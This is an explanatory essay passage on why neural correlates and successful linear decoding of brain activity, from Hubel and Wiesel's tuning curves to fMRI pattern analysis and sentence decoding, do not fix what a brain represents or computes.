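# Why neural correlates and successful decoding do not fix the computation a brain performs

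## Neural correlates, decoding and computation: the basic concepts

Many neurons in the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cerebral cortex, fire most when a line in one small part of the visual field has a particular orientation. Hubel and Wiesel (1968), in *Receptive fields and functional architecture of monkey striate cortex*, recorded from 272 single cells in macaques while showing the animals slits of light, dark bars and edges. The most common type, 177 of the 272 cells, responded most strongly to one orientation. Firing weakened as the experimenters turned the line away from that orientation, and usually stopped long before the line had turned 90 degrees. For most cells, they could determine the best orientation to within 5 to 10 degrees.

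Activity of this sort is a neural correlate, which is brain activity that varies statistically with a stimulus feature. A stimulus feature is a property of what the experimenter presents, such as the orientation of a line or the meaning of a word. The term "neural correlate" is best known from research on consciousness, but it applies to any feature. Neuroscientists often conclude from such a correlation that the neuron represents orientation, or that the brain computes with it. A representation is an internal state that has content, so it can be correct or mistaken, and that plays its role in the system because of that content. Neuroscientists and philosophers disagree about whether a correlation supports either conclusion.

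The function of an orientation-tuned neuron is not obvious. Hubel and Wiesel's monkeys were lightly anaesthetised, so they were not using the lines their cells responded to. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) observes that one such cell could stand for an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects or a small element of a texture, since its firing correlates with all three. By the 1970s, researchers also disagreed about what the whole population of cells was doing. Some thought the cells were feature detectors, each signalling a bar or an edge. Others thought the visual cortex performed something like a Fourier analysis, which breaks an image into wave patterns of different spacings and orientations.

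Marr and Hildreth (1980), in *Theory of Edge Detection*, criticised both the view that these cells detect features such as bars and the view that they perform Fourier analysis. A supposed bar detector may fire more vigorously for a bright edge than for a dim bar, and the cells respond to too wide a range of spacings, within too small a patch of the image, to be suitable for Fourier analysis. Their larger objection was that neither approach gave direct information about the goals of early vision.

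### Tuning curves, encoding models and decoders

A tuning curve is a graph of a neuron's average response against a stimulus feature. For orientation, it is typically bell-shaped, peaking at the neuron's preferred orientation. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, regard the tuning curve as a useful first description but warn against treating it as a mechanism, because a neuron's firing also depends on the surrounding scene, what came just before, and the state of the network around it. An orientation curve also leaves out other stimulus features that affect the response. About half of the cells of Hubel and Wiesel's most common type responded very differently to opposite directions of movement, and some responded to slits but not to edges.

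An encoding model extends the same idea. It takes one or more stimulus features and predicts the brain activity that they will produce. A decoder is a statistical model that runs the other way, from brain activity to a stimulus feature or to some other variable, such as a movement. The most widely used type is the linear decoder, which takes a weighted sum of the recorded activities and, if it has to choose between two categories, compares the sum with a threshold:

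w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ > b

Here r₁ to rₙ are the activities of n neurons or n voxels (the small blocks of tissue that a brain scanner measures), w₁ to wₙ are the weights, and b is the threshold. In an example from *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018), the decoder outputs "cat" or "dog" depending on which side of the threshold the sum falls. The researcher adjusts the weights on one part of the data to get as many outputs right as possible, then tests the decoder on data not used for fitting.

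A linear decoder's weights do not reliably show where the information sits. Kriegeskorte and Douglas give an example with two voxels, only one of which carries any information about the stimulus. Because the two voxels share noise, the best linear decoder gives the uninformative one a substantial negative weight to cancel the noise in the other.

Encoding and decoding models also differ in direction. An encoding model for a sensory area predicts activity from the stimulus, the same direction in which the brain works, whereas a decoder that recovers the stimulus works in reverse. For this reason, Kriegeskorte and Douglas write that decoding reveals "the products, not the process" of brain computation. An encoding model that follows the brain's direction may still not describe the process, because two quite different circuits can produce the same responses to the same stimuli.

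### Mutual information and the retina

If a decoder does reliably better than chance on new data, the activity must contain information about the decoded variable. The standard measure is mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about the stimulus S that comes from learning the response R:

I(S; R) = H(S) − H(S | R)

H(S) is the uncertainty about the stimulus before observing the response, and H(S | R) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards, both in bits. Suppose a line appears at 0, 45, 90 or 135 degrees, each equally often. The uncertainty is then 2 bits, because identifying the orientation takes two yes-or-no questions. An idealised neuron without noise, tuned to 0 degrees, fires strongly at 0, weakly at both 45 and 135, and not at all at 90. A strong response or silence therefore identifies the orientation. A weak response, which occurs half the time, leaves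 two possible orientations and so 1 bit of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is half a bit, so the mutual information is 1.5 bits. Adding a neuron tuned to 45 degrees would distinguish these two orientations, which is why researchers usually decode from many neurons together.

Mutual information is symmetric because the stimulus carries exactly as much information about the response as the response does about the stimulus. It therefore cannot be used to distinguish causes from effects, let alone to identify a purpose. Its value also depends on how often each stimulus occurs, which the experimenter chooses in a laboratory.

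A theorem called the data processing inequality limits what later stages of a pathway can contain. If a later response R₂ depends on the stimulus only by way of an earlier response R₁, then

I(S; R₂) ≤ I(S; R₁)

Processing can lose or rearrange information about the stimulus, but it cannot add any. *Assessing the Relevance of Specific Response Features in the Neural Code* points out that decoders are also limited in this way, so the best possible decoder of the later response cannot be more accurate than the best possible decoder of the earlier one. These limits apply when information about the stimulus reaches the later response only through the earlier one. If the subject also hears a bark, the cortex may have information about the dog that never passed through the eye.

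All the visual information that the cortex receives from the eyes comes through the retina, so retinal activity over time contains all of that information and much more. *The restless brain* roughly estimates that about ten billion bits per second arrive at the retina, a million leave it along the optic nerve and ten thousand reach the input layer of the primary visual cortex. Any visual information in a face-selective region about the face in view was present in the retina first. With enough recordings and a powerful enough decoder, one could in principle identify the face from retinal activity, yet nobody says that the retina recognises faces. *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding* (Glaser, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020) similarly points out that classifying images accurately from retinal recordings would not make image classification the retina's purpose.

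The presence of information is too weak a criterion for representation, because by that criterion the retina would represent everything that anyone ever recognises by sight. One reply is that later regions hold the information in a different format. A linear decoder can use retinal activity to tell one photograph of a cat from one photograph of a dog, because any two distinct images produce distinct patterns there. It can also do this for a larger set of photographs if it is tested on the same ones it was trained on. It should fail on new cats and dogs, because the retinal patterns for the two categories are, in Kriegeskorte and Douglas's words, "hopelessly entangled". If a linear decoder succeeds with new animals using activity from a later region, this indicates that a single neuron receiving enough of that activity could read out the category by summing its inputs.

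That difference is important, but it concerns what a later neuron *could* do. Baker and colleagues describe a rat searching a maze for food. Details of the texture of the maze walls might be linearly decodable from its brain even though they make no difference to the search. Information can also be relevant to an animal's goals and easy to read out, yet still go unused. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Cognitive computational neuroscience*, therefore treat "representing" as the additional claim that the information serves to inform the regions receiving the signals. They want further evidence for this claim, about effects on other regions and on behaviour. This standard is stricter than the decoder's dictum, which holds that successful decoding is by itself strong evidence of what the activity represents.

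### Marr's three levels

The word "computation" covers both the function from inputs to outputs that a system carries out and the procedure by which it does so. The neuroscientist David Marr separated the two and also asked why that function is the right one. He introduces this scheme with the example of a supermarket cash register in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of *Vision* (1982).

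Marr's level of computational theory describes the problem a system solves, which for a cash register is addition. The register adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers and shops require of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the total should not depend on the order of the goods or on whether they are split into two piles, and returning an item should cancel its price. Marr notes that these conditions define addition. The level of representation and procedure describes how the register adds. It might use decimal digits, start with the rightmost column and carry when a sum exceeds 9. The level of physical realisation describes the parts that carry out the procedure, such as wheels or transistors. The levels constrain one another only loosely. A child with a pencil may follow the same procedure as the register, and a machine that works in binary solves the same problem by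 a different procedure.

Marr and Hildreth's theory of edge detection covers the same three levels for the cells from the start of this section. The problem is to find the places where brightness changes sharply, because these tend to correspond to useful facts about the world, such as a change of surface or the border of a shadow. The procedure is to blur the image to a chosen scale, compute the second derivative of brightness and mark the points where it crosses zero, where brightness changes fastest. In the proposed physical realisation, cells with circular receptive fields do the blurring and differentiation, and some of the orientation-tuned cells detect short straight segments of the zero-crossings.

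Orientation tuning is compatible with this theory, but it does not belong to any one of the levels alone. It relates a cell's firing rate to a feature outside the animal that the experimenter chose to vary, so a complete physical description of the cell alone would not include it. A tuning curve gives the outcome of the steps between eye and cell but omits the steps, so it is not a procedure. It also does not specify a problem, since cells tuned to orientation would be useful for finding edges, classifying textures and analysing an image into waves. Orientation tuning still constrains theories at every level, because it rules out any account in which the primary visual cortex discards orientation.

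Marr wrote that studying perception through neurons alone was like "trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers". He thought that even finding a cell that fired only at the sight of one's grandmother would not explain how to build such a cell or why a brain would need one. He allowed that neurophysiology could help to identify the representations a brain uses, but urged extreme caution in drawing such conclusions until one knew what information the system had to represent.

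Marr's own approach does not remove the difficulty, however, because even a convincing statement of the problem does not determine which procedure the brain uses to solve it. He and Tomaso Poggio proposed a procedure for combining the images from the two eyes, then concluded from experiments on human perception that the brain does not use it. They replaced the procedure but kept their theory of the problem.

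### Underdetermination

Evidence underdetermines a conclusion when it fits more than one account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. They cannot have bought six oranges, but they may have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. This underdetermination is practical, since looking in the bag would resolve it.

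In other cases no observation could decide between the hypotheses. Newton's physics, for example, makes the same predictions whether the universe as a whole is at rest or moving at a constant velocity. General worries of this sort go back to the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who argued around the start of the twentieth century that physicists can only test hypotheses in groups, so a failed prediction does not show which hypothesis in the group is false. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the argument to all knowledge.

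Further experiments could help answer much of what orientation tuning leaves open. An experimenter can present textures without clear edges, trace where the cell sends its signals, or silence it and see what the animal can no longer do. The kind of data matters as well as the amount. We would learn very little about what later areas do with the cells' output from ten thousand more tuning curves from anaesthetised monkeys. Whether anything would remain open if we knew every cell, connection and effect is a separate and more contentious question.

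The missing evidence is largely about what produces the recorded activity and what uses it. The producer of a representation is the mechanism that generates it. Hubel and Wiesel proposed, for example, that the simplest orientation-tuned cells get their tuning from the converging inputs of cells in the lateral geniculate body, a relay between eye and cortex. The consumer is the mechanism that responds to the representation and uses it to guide behaviour or further processing. Philosophical theories of content differ over how much weight each should have. The boundary between producer and consumer depends on the region under study, because the step from one area to the next uses the earlier area's representation to produce the later area's.

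Horace Barlow's work on the frog, which Marr quotes at length, shows what evidence about how a signal is used can add. Barlow found cells in the frog's retina that fired most for a small black disc moving rapidly to and fro. He suggested that they were "bug detectors", based both on this tuning and on the behaviour of intact frogs, which will often turn towards the same disc, jump and snap.

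## The case for reading representation off successful decoding

Experimenters can rarely record from single cells in the human brain as Barlow did in the frog's retina. Much of what they know about human visual areas comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. Since 2001, many of them have used multivariate pattern analysis, which runs decoders on the patterns that fMRI records, to draw conclusions about what each brain region represents. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call the principle behind these conclusions the decoder's dictum. They argue that the dictum is false, but they also reconstruct the reasoning that makes it attractive, which is considerably stronger than an appeal to correlation alone.

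### A pattern analysis step by step

Ritchie and colleagues illustrate the method with a hypothetical experiment. People lie in a scanner and look at two gratings, which are patterns of parallel stripes. The gratings differ in orientation, and each appears on many trials. The experimenter wants to know whether activity in the primary visual cortex (V1) differs between the two gratings.

The experimenter first measures the response of every voxel on every trial. For example, in *Decoding the visual and subjective contents of the human brain*, Kamitani and Tong (2005) showed each grating for 16 seconds. They shifted the recording by four seconds, because the blood response lags behind the neural activity, and averaged each voxel's signal over the trial.

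Kamitani and Tong next ranked the voxels in each visual area by how strongly they responded to a separate display of flickering random dots, and kept the most active ones for analysis. The dots had no particular orientation, so this did not favour voxels that happened to distinguish the gratings.

The experimenter then trains the decoder. Each trial is a point in a space with one dimension per voxel. A linear decoder divides this space with a flat boundary, and training finds weights and a threshold that put most trials with one grating on one side and most trials with the other grating on the other. Kamitani and Tong used a linear support vector machine. As Weiskopf explains in *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind*, this type of decoder is trained to find the boundary with the widest gap to the nearest trials of each category.

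Finally, the experimenter tests the decoder on data not used in training. Kamitani and Tong held back one run (a continuous stretch of scanning), trained the decoder on all the others, and tested it on the one they had held back. They repeated this until they had tested every run. With two gratings, guessing gives 50% correct, so an accuracy reliably above 50% means that the two gratings produce different patterns.

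A decoder can succeed even if each voxel is almost useless by itself. Suppose that a voxel's average response differs between the two gratings by only a fifth of the standard deviation of its noise. A threshold halfway between the two averages will then give the right answer on 54% of trials. If the noise is normally distributed and independent from voxel to voxel, a decoder that combines n such voxels has an accuracy of

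Φ(0.1 × √n)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This comes to 84% for 100 voxels and 98% for 400. Real voxels share some of their noise, so the actual figures will differ, but the calculation shows why pooling many weak preferences can work so well.

### The experiments of 2001 and 2005

Before 2001, most fMRI researchers averaged the activity across a region and looked for what raised the average. Using this approach, researchers had found a patch in the temporal lobe, the fusiform face area, that responds more to faces than to other objects, and many took it to be a specialised face-processing module. Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues (2001), in *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex*, instead examined the whole pattern of strong and weak responses across the underside of the temporal lobe.

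They scanned six people viewing faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and nonsense images. They split each person's data into odd and even runs and compared the patterns. If chairs have a distinctive pattern, their pattern in the even runs should correlate better with their pattern in the odd runs than with the pattern for shoes. This test identified the right category in 96% of pairwise comparisons.

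More surprisingly, accuracy fell only to 94% when Haxby and colleagues removed the voxels that responded most strongly to either of the two categories being compared. Using only the small region that responded most to faces, they could still identify what people were looking at with 83% accuracy, and they did better than chance for every category except shoes. They concluded that representations of faces and objects are spread widely over this part of the cortex and overlap.

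Haxby and colleagues recognised that the patterns might reflect the average brightness or contrast of the photographs rather than their category. They checked this using an earlier experiment with both photographs and line drawings of faces, houses and chairs. The patterns for photographs identified the category of the line drawings, and vice versa, in 96% of comparisons, which makes brightness an unlikely explanation. Their conclusion about how the cortex is organised was less secure. In *A Cautionary Tale for fMRI Interpretation*, Cowell and Cottrell trained a network model on photographs from six categories and ran pattern analyses on one of its layers. The results agreed with both the findings of Haxby and colleagues and a 2002 study that appeared to contradict those findings.

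Kamitani and Tong's experiment on orientation seemed even less likely to succeed. V1 neurons with similar preferred orientations sit together in columns. In monkeys these columns are 0.3 to 0.5 millimetres wide, while the voxels in the experiment measured 3 millimetres on each side. According to *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* (de Wit et al., 2016), a typical V1 voxel of about this size contains roughly 40,000 neurons. One would expect such a large mixture to respond about equally to every orientation.

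Individual voxels showed very little selectivity for orientation. But when Kamitani and Tong combined 400 voxels from V1 and neighbouring V2, their decoder predicted which of eight orientations a person was viewing. Its typical error ranged from 18 to 31 degrees across the four subjects, compared with about 53 degrees for guessing. A decoder trained on one day's data worked almost as well on data from the same person more than a month later.

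They then superimposed two gratings, one tilted at 45 degrees and the other at 135, and asked people to attend to one of them. The decoder had been trained only on patterns from single gratings, yet its output matched the attended grating on nearly 80% of trials. The image was the same whichever grating people attended to, so the difference in the decoder's output had to come from the person. Results like this encouraged bold descriptions of the method, such as the claim by Haynes and Rees (2006), in *Decoding mental states from brain activity in humans*, that it was now possible to "accurately decode a person's conscious experience" from non-invasive measurements.

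### From decodability to representation

Ritchie and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning behind the dictum roughly as follows:

1. If a decoder can distinguish two conditions from brain activity, then the activity contains information about the difference between them.
2. If a population of neurons represents something, there must be some way to decode it from their activity, since otherwise the rest of the brain could not use it.
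3. A representation is a state that carries information about what reliably causes it, in a format that allows the state to function as a carrier of that information.
4. Linear decoders resemble the brain's own readout closely enough that whatever they can extract is in a usable format.
5. Therefore, if a linear decoder succeeds, this is good evidence that the activity represents the decoded information.

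The claim about format protects this argument from the objection that the retina would represent everything we see. Ritchie and colleagues quote a 2014 review in which D. D. Cox writes that the problem of vision "is not one of information content, but of format". On this view, the temporal lobe represents cats and the retina does not, because a simple readout can recover the category only from the temporal lobe.

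One argument for linear decoders is that they resemble the brain's own readout. To a first approximation, a neuron also takes a weighted sum of its inputs and fires if the total is high enough. In *Representational geometry*, Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) say that a population of neurons explicitly represents a property if one can read it out "by means of a linear combination of the activities of the neurons".

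This also explains why proponents of decoding are wary of more powerful decoders. Kamitani and Tong warned that a flexible nonlinear decoder could construct its own orientation filters, and might then succeed even if no voxel responded more to one orientation than another. Its success would then be due to its own computation rather than the brain's.

To test their method, they applied the linear decoder directly to the pixels of the gratings. It did poorly, because they had shifted the stripes at random between presentations, so no single pixel was reliably lighter or darker for a given orientation. It succeeded when they first passed the images through nonlinear orientation filters similar to V1 neurons. Since it also succeeded on the brain data, something between the image and the scanner must have made orientation linearly decodable. This is probably the best evidence that linear decoding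 can reveal some of the brain's processing as well as the presence of information.

Researchers use linear decoders partly for convenience, however. Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that single neurons can also carry out some simple nonlinear readouts, so a neuron may have direct access to information that a linear decoder misses. The argument also concerns a neuron that receives signals from other neurons, whereas most of the experiments decode from voxels, which no neuron receives as input. A decoder that takes a weighted sum of blood-oxygen signals, each averaged over tens of thousands of cells, does the same arithmetic as a neuron but on quite different quantities.

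### What linear decoders pick up

Ritchie and colleagues accept, for the sake of argument, that information at least partly determines what a neural state represents. They object that we rarely know which information a decoder is using. Linear decoders are simple but "informationally greedy", meaning they exploit almost any difference between two conditions that a weighted sum can capture. Their training does not favour differences that the brain itself uses.

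Their main example is the decoding of orientation from V1. This ought to be an easy case, because single-neuron recordings had shown decades earlier that V1 neurons are tuned to orientation. Yet researchers have disagreed for years about why the decoding works, and there are at least three explanations.

Kamitani and Tong thought their decoder worked because of how orientation columns are arranged. If the columns are slightly irregular, a voxel will contain a few more neurons that prefer one orientation than another, and a decoder can pool these small biases across voxels. In their simulations, orientation could be decoded from irregular columns, but not from perfectly regular ones once they allowed for small head movements.

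Another explanation is that V1 has a large-scale map of orientation preferences. For example, neurons may respond somewhat more strongly to lines that point towards the centre of gaze. A vertical grating would then produce more activity in the parts of V1 that correspond to places above and below the centre, and a horizontal grating in the parts that correspond to places on either side. The decoder would not need any information from individual columns. Kamitani and Tong had considered this and removed the overall response in each of 16 sectors around the centre of gaze. The average error rose only from 22.7 to 26.7 degrees, so they concluded that such a bias made at most a small contribution.

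The third explanation concerns the edge of the grating, where V1's response depends on whether the stripes run along the edge or into it. Rotating the grating changes where along the edge the stripes do each, so every orientation produces its own large-scale pattern of activity. Roth, Heeger and Merriam (2018), in *Stimulus vignetting and orientation selectivity in human visual cortex*, simulated this effect in a model of V1 and confirmed the model's predictions with fMRI. They found that the effect can completely determine the orientation selectivity that fMRI measures, and suggested that a large body of research may have measured this edge effect by accident.

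The evidence is mixed. *Local opposite orientation preferences in V1* (Alink, Walther and colleagues, 2017) had already reported neighbouring voxels with opposite preferences in a small patch of V1, which a large-scale map cannot fully explain. *Natural scene sampling reveals reliable coarse-scale orientation tuning in human V1* (Roth, Kay and Merriam, 2022) used a stronger scanner and natural images, compensated for the edge effect, and still found reliable orientation tuning, arranged in a coarse map. So fMRI seems to pick up genuine orientation preferences in V1. But it took about seventeen years after the original experiment to establish this, in the area of the cortex where researchers had the most independent knowledge. In a region whose neurons nobody has recorded, a decoding result would look the same whether it came from tuned neurons or from the edge of the display.

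Decoding accuracy can also mislead researchers who compare brain regions. Most neurons in V5/MT+, an area of the visual cortex that specialises in motion, are tuned to the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in V1. Yet according to Ritchie and colleagues, a 2009 study by Seymour and others decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from V5/MT+. Ranking the two areas by accuracy would make V1 the motion area. Seymour and colleagues did not conclude this, because they suspected that differences in how the two areas are organised might explain the result.

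A likely cause is another effect of the display's edge. *Brain representations of motion and position in the double-drift illusion* reports that V1, V2 and V3 respond more strongly to motion away from the edge, which gives each direction of motion a distinctive large-scale pattern. V5/MT+ does not show this bias, and its organisation may also make direction harder to decode. *Decoding the direction of imagined visual motion* notes that neighbouring columns in V5/MT+ may prefer opposite directions, so a voxel covering both would show little preference for either.

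Failures to decode are no easier to interpret. In *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA*, Dubois, de Berker and Tsao (2015) compared single-neuron recordings with fMRI scans of face-selective patches in the macaque temporal lobe. Both methods revealed the viewpoint from which the monkey saw a face. Single neurons in the anterior patches also carried strong information about whose face it was, but a decoder could not recover any of this from the fMRI data. The contrast was clearest in a patch called AL, where neurons encode both identity and viewpoint. Dubois and colleagues attribute the failure to the fact that neurons with similar responses to identity cluster only weakly, so most of the differences between neurons disappear in the average that a voxel measures.

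One can express both problems in terms of Bayes' theorem. Let R be the hypothesis that a region represents some feature, and D the result that a decoder recovers this feature from the region. Then

P(R | D) / P(not R | D) = [P(D | R) / P(D | not R)] × [P(R) / P(not R)]

Successful decoding is strong evidence for representation only if P(D | R) is much larger than P(D | not R), which requires that decoding would seldom succeed without representation. P(D | not R) is higher than it seems because linear decoders use any difference in activity that helps them separate the categories. For example, they can recover some information about object category from early visual cortex, although V1 represents simple features such as orientation. The face patches show that P(D | R) can also be low, at least with fMRI. Both probabilities depend on the stimuli, the scanner and the arrangement of neurons in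 the region. The ratio may well be high in some experiments, but we can't tell which ones from the decoding result.

### Replies on behalf of the dictum

Some decoding studies avoid the dictum. In one experiment that Ritchie and colleagues mention, people saw objects away from the centre of gaze, and the experimenters decoded the objects' shapes from the part of V1 that corresponds to the centre. The experimenters took this as evidence of feedback from higher areas, not as a discovery about what V1 represents.

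But the inference is also common, and has been since the method's early years. Norman (2006), in *Beyond mind-reading*, described pattern analysis as aiming to "decode the information that is represented" in a pattern of activity. Twenty years later, Khayat, Ahissar and Hochstein (2026) made the inference in the title of their study of how people perceive the average orientation of a group of elements, *Neural Patterns Reveal Lateral Occipital Complex Representation of Ensemble Mean Orientation*. Other recent authors have used more cautious wording. Wen, Thompson and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Trial fMRI Decoding of 3D Motion with Stereoscopic and Perspective Cues*, report that they could decode from V1 and three motion areas whether an object was moving towards or away from the viewer, which is a claim about decodability. Methodological work by Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) rejects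 the inference from linear decodability to representation.

A defender might instead restrict the dictum to the region where decoding works best. This would deal with the weak traces of object category in V1, since category decoding is much better in the temporal lobe. But the restriction fails for motion and colour. Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe an fMRI study by Brouwer and Heeger in which colour decoding was most accurate in V1. However, the similarities between activity patterns in V4, a later area, matched the similarities people perceive between colours, while those in V1 did not.

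Kriegeskorte and Kievit conclude that researchers should look at more than whether two patterns are distinguishable. They measure the distance between the activity patterns for every pair of stimuli and study the full set of distances, which they call the representational geometry. This is a more demanding test than decoding, because many different geometries would let a decoder separate the same two categories. Ritchie and colleagues also favour this approach if researchers use the distances to predict how people judge or respond to the stimuli.

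Perhaps the best reply is that most of these counterexamples are about fMRI. The edge effects matter so much because voxels average away the finer differences between neurons, and in the face patches, recordings from single neurons succeeded where fMRI failed. One could therefore give up the dictum for brain scans and keep it for large recordings of individual neurons, where a decoder is also much more like a downstream neuron. This would remove much of the uncertainty about what the decoder picks up. But because the experimenter fits the decoder, its success would still show only that a downstream neuron *could* extract the information, not that any neuron has the connections to do so.

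### Products without the process

Hebart and Baker (2017), in *Deconstructing multivariate decoding for the study of brain function*, trace much of the confusion about decoding to the origins of the method. Engineers developed these decoders to make accurate predictions, and for that purpose the source of the information does not matter. In 2006, a competition in Pittsburgh invited teams to predict from fMRI data how people had rated segments of a film, including the objects, sounds and emotions in them. The winners were data scientists who admitted to knowing little about the brain. Many of the voxels their decoder relied on were in the ventricles, the brain's fluid-filled cavities, and in other places where the signal mostly reflects physiological noise. The decoder may have been using head movements and changes in this noise. Its excellent predictions are therefore not evidence that the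 ventricles represent the content of the film.

The same problem can arise with signals that do come from neurons. Weiskopf compares them to biomarkers in medicine, which may indicate a disease without being part of its cause. If one region carries out a cognitive process and a second is reliably active at the same time, activity in either will predict the process equally well, but only activity in the first explains it.

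Kriegeskorte and Douglas defend a more modest use of decoding that survives most of these objections. They treat successful decoding as evidence that a region contains certain information in a format the decoder can use, and they say that downstream neurons *might* use it too. Decoding is easy to overinterpret even as a guide to the products of brain computation. Accuracy is typically well above chance but far from perfect, which does not show that the neurons separate two categories cleanly. The errors might come from noise in the measurements, or the categories might overlap in the neural activity itself.

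Some decoders produce a picture of what a person was looking at. To make these pictures look realistic, researchers often build in assumptions about what natural images are like, and the decoder then fills in details that the brain activity did not supply. A sharp, lifelike reconstruction is therefore not evidence that the cortex contained all of that detail. Kriegeskorte and Douglas advise comparing the reconstruction with the original image and taking into account how many other images the decoder could have produced.

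Decoding provides some evidence about what a region does. A linear decoder's success with new cats and dogs, for example, rules out theories on which the region contains only a raw copy of the image. But Kriegeskorte and Douglas say such results constrain theories only weakly, because many different features would produce the same result. The region might distinguish cats from dogs by the shape of their ears or their eyes. They suggest testing whether the decoder still works on artificial images that contain only some of these features. This could identify the features that the region's activity reflects, but it would not explain how the brain extracts them from the light that reaches the eye.

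## The argument that decoding leaves task and mechanism open

Ritchie and colleagues object that a decoder may be using something other than the feature of interest, such as the edge of the display. Suppose that better experiments removed this problem, so that one could record every neuron in a region without noise and know exactly what information the decoder was using. Gauthier and Ivanova (2018), in *Does the brain represent words?*, make an argument that would still apply. It runs roughly as follows:

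1. The claim that brain activity represents something is incomplete until it specifies what mechanism produces the activity, what mechanism consumes it and what task the consumer is solving.
2. A decoding result shows that an experimenter can predict a feature from the activity. It specifies no producer, no consumer and no task.
3. The same decoding result is therefore compatible with many combinations of producer, consumer and task.
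4. So successful decoding does not establish what the activity represents, or what computation it is part of.

For the first premise, Gauthier and Ivanova cite the philosophers David Papineau, who holds that a state's content depends on how the state is used, and Fred Dretske, who holds that it depends on what the state has the function of indicating. If both theories were wrong and a state's content were simply the information it carries, decoding might well reveal content. It would still not reveal the computation, because that part of the argument needs only the second and third premises.

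Gauthier and Ivanova sometimes put the first premise more strongly and call talk of representation "meaningless" without these details. This seems too strong, and the argument only needs the weaker version. Doctors knew that aspirin relieved pain long before anyone knew how, and their claim was true and useful, though incomplete.

### Three units and sixteen functions

A system with three units shows how one decoding result can fit several computations. It has two inputs, a and b, each either 0 or 1. The first unit's activity equals a, the second's equals b, and the third's equals their product, ab. The last two columns of the table give two functions the system might be used to compute. AND is 1 only when both inputs are 1, and XOR ("exclusive or") is 1 only when exactly one of them is.

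| a | b | ab | AND | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A function of this kind assigns 0 or 1 to each of the four input pairs, so there are 2⁴ = 16 of them. A linear decoder with a constant term computes

c₀ + c₁a + c₂b + c₃ab

and for any of the 16 functions f, the following weights give exactly the right output on all four input pairs:

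c₀ = f(0,0)
c₁ = f(1,0) − f(0,0)
c₂ = f(0,1) − f(0,0)
c₃ = f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

An experimenter who followed the decoder's dictum would have to conclude that three units represent AND, XOR and more than a dozen other functions at the same time.

The three units can feed a consumer that also takes a weighted sum. With weights (0, 0, 1), its output is ab, which is AND, as in the lock of a safe that opens only when two people turn their keys. With weights (1, 1, −2), its output is a + b − 2ab, which is XOR, as in a hall light that is on when exactly one of its two switches is up. The units behave identically in the safe and the light, so any decoder applied to them gives the same results for both. A decoder can recover XOR perfectly from the units in the safe, although nothing in the safe uses XOR.

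Decoding XOR with a weighted sum and a threshold does show that some unit combines the inputs nonlinearly. If the system had only the first two units, this method could recover 14 of the 16 functions, but not XOR or its opposite. Success with XOR is therefore evidence about the format of the information, as defenders of linear decoding claim, but it doesn't show which part of the system, if any, uses that information.

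There could also be two consumers at once, one for each function. Something like this is plausible in the brain, where different downstream areas could in principle each read out a different variable from the same cells. *The geometry of cognition* (2026) describes recordings in which responses related to category and timing occupied different directions in the activity of one population, although the neurons did not fall into separate groups.

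Neurons like the third unit, which respond to combinations of variables, make the problem worse. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a 2013 analysis of prefrontal neurons found that such mixing raised the dimension of the population's activity to the maximum the researchers could estimate, after they enlarged the sample by resampling. When activity has its maximum dimension, and noise is ignored, a linear decoder can recover any division of the experimental conditions into two groups. With ten conditions, there are 1,024 ways to assign the labels 0 and 1. So the higher the dimension of the activity, the less we learn from any particular decoder's success about how the brain uses that activity.

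The producer is open too. The third unit might multiply its inputs, or it might add them, subtract 1 and stay silent if the result is negative:

max(0, a + b − 1)

The two procedures give the same output for all four input pairs of 0s and 1s, so no analysis of the unit's responses to those inputs can show which one it uses, however many trials an experimenter runs. Their outputs differ for intermediate values. If a = 0.5 and b = 0.8, multiplication gives 0.4 and the other procedure gives 0.3.

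Two producers and two consumers can be combined into four different systems with the same decoding results. Even knowing the consumer's function would not fully specify the task in Marr's sense, since an AND consumer could open a safe or set off an alarm. But this underdetermination is only practical, because one could test intermediate inputs, trace the connections or record the consumer's output. One could also switch off the third unit. The safe would then never open, and the light would come on when either or both switches were up.

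### Decoding sentences from brain scans

Gauthier and Ivanova tested whether real decoding results are similarly permissive, using data from *Toward a universal decoder of linguistic meaning from brain activation* (Pereira, Lou and colleagues, 2018). Pereira and colleagues wanted a decoder that could infer the meaning of any word or sentence from an fMRI scan. They described each word with a GloVe vector, a list of 300 numbers derived from how often words occur near one another in a very large body of text. Words used in similar contexts get similar vectors.

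Pereira and colleagues sorted about 30,000 words into 200 clusters, dropped 20 that were hard to interpret, and picked one word from each of the other 180. They used this sample because scanning people while they read an entire vocabulary would have taken too long. Sixteen people read the words in the scanner, and each word appeared with a sentence, a picture or related words to make its meaning clear. The decoder learned to predict a word's vector from the 5,000 most informative voxels in each person's brain.

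They then tried the decoder on sentences. In one experiment, eight people read 96 encyclopedia-style passages of four sentences each, 384 sentences in all. The vector for a sentence was the average of the vectors for its content words. When the decoder had to match two scans to two sentences, it was right for 81% of pairs on different topics, such as accordions and butterflies, and for 68% of pairs from the same passage. Pereira and colleagues also ranked all the sentences by their similarity to the decoder's output. The average score was 0.76, where 1 means that the correct sentence always comes first and 0.5 is chance.

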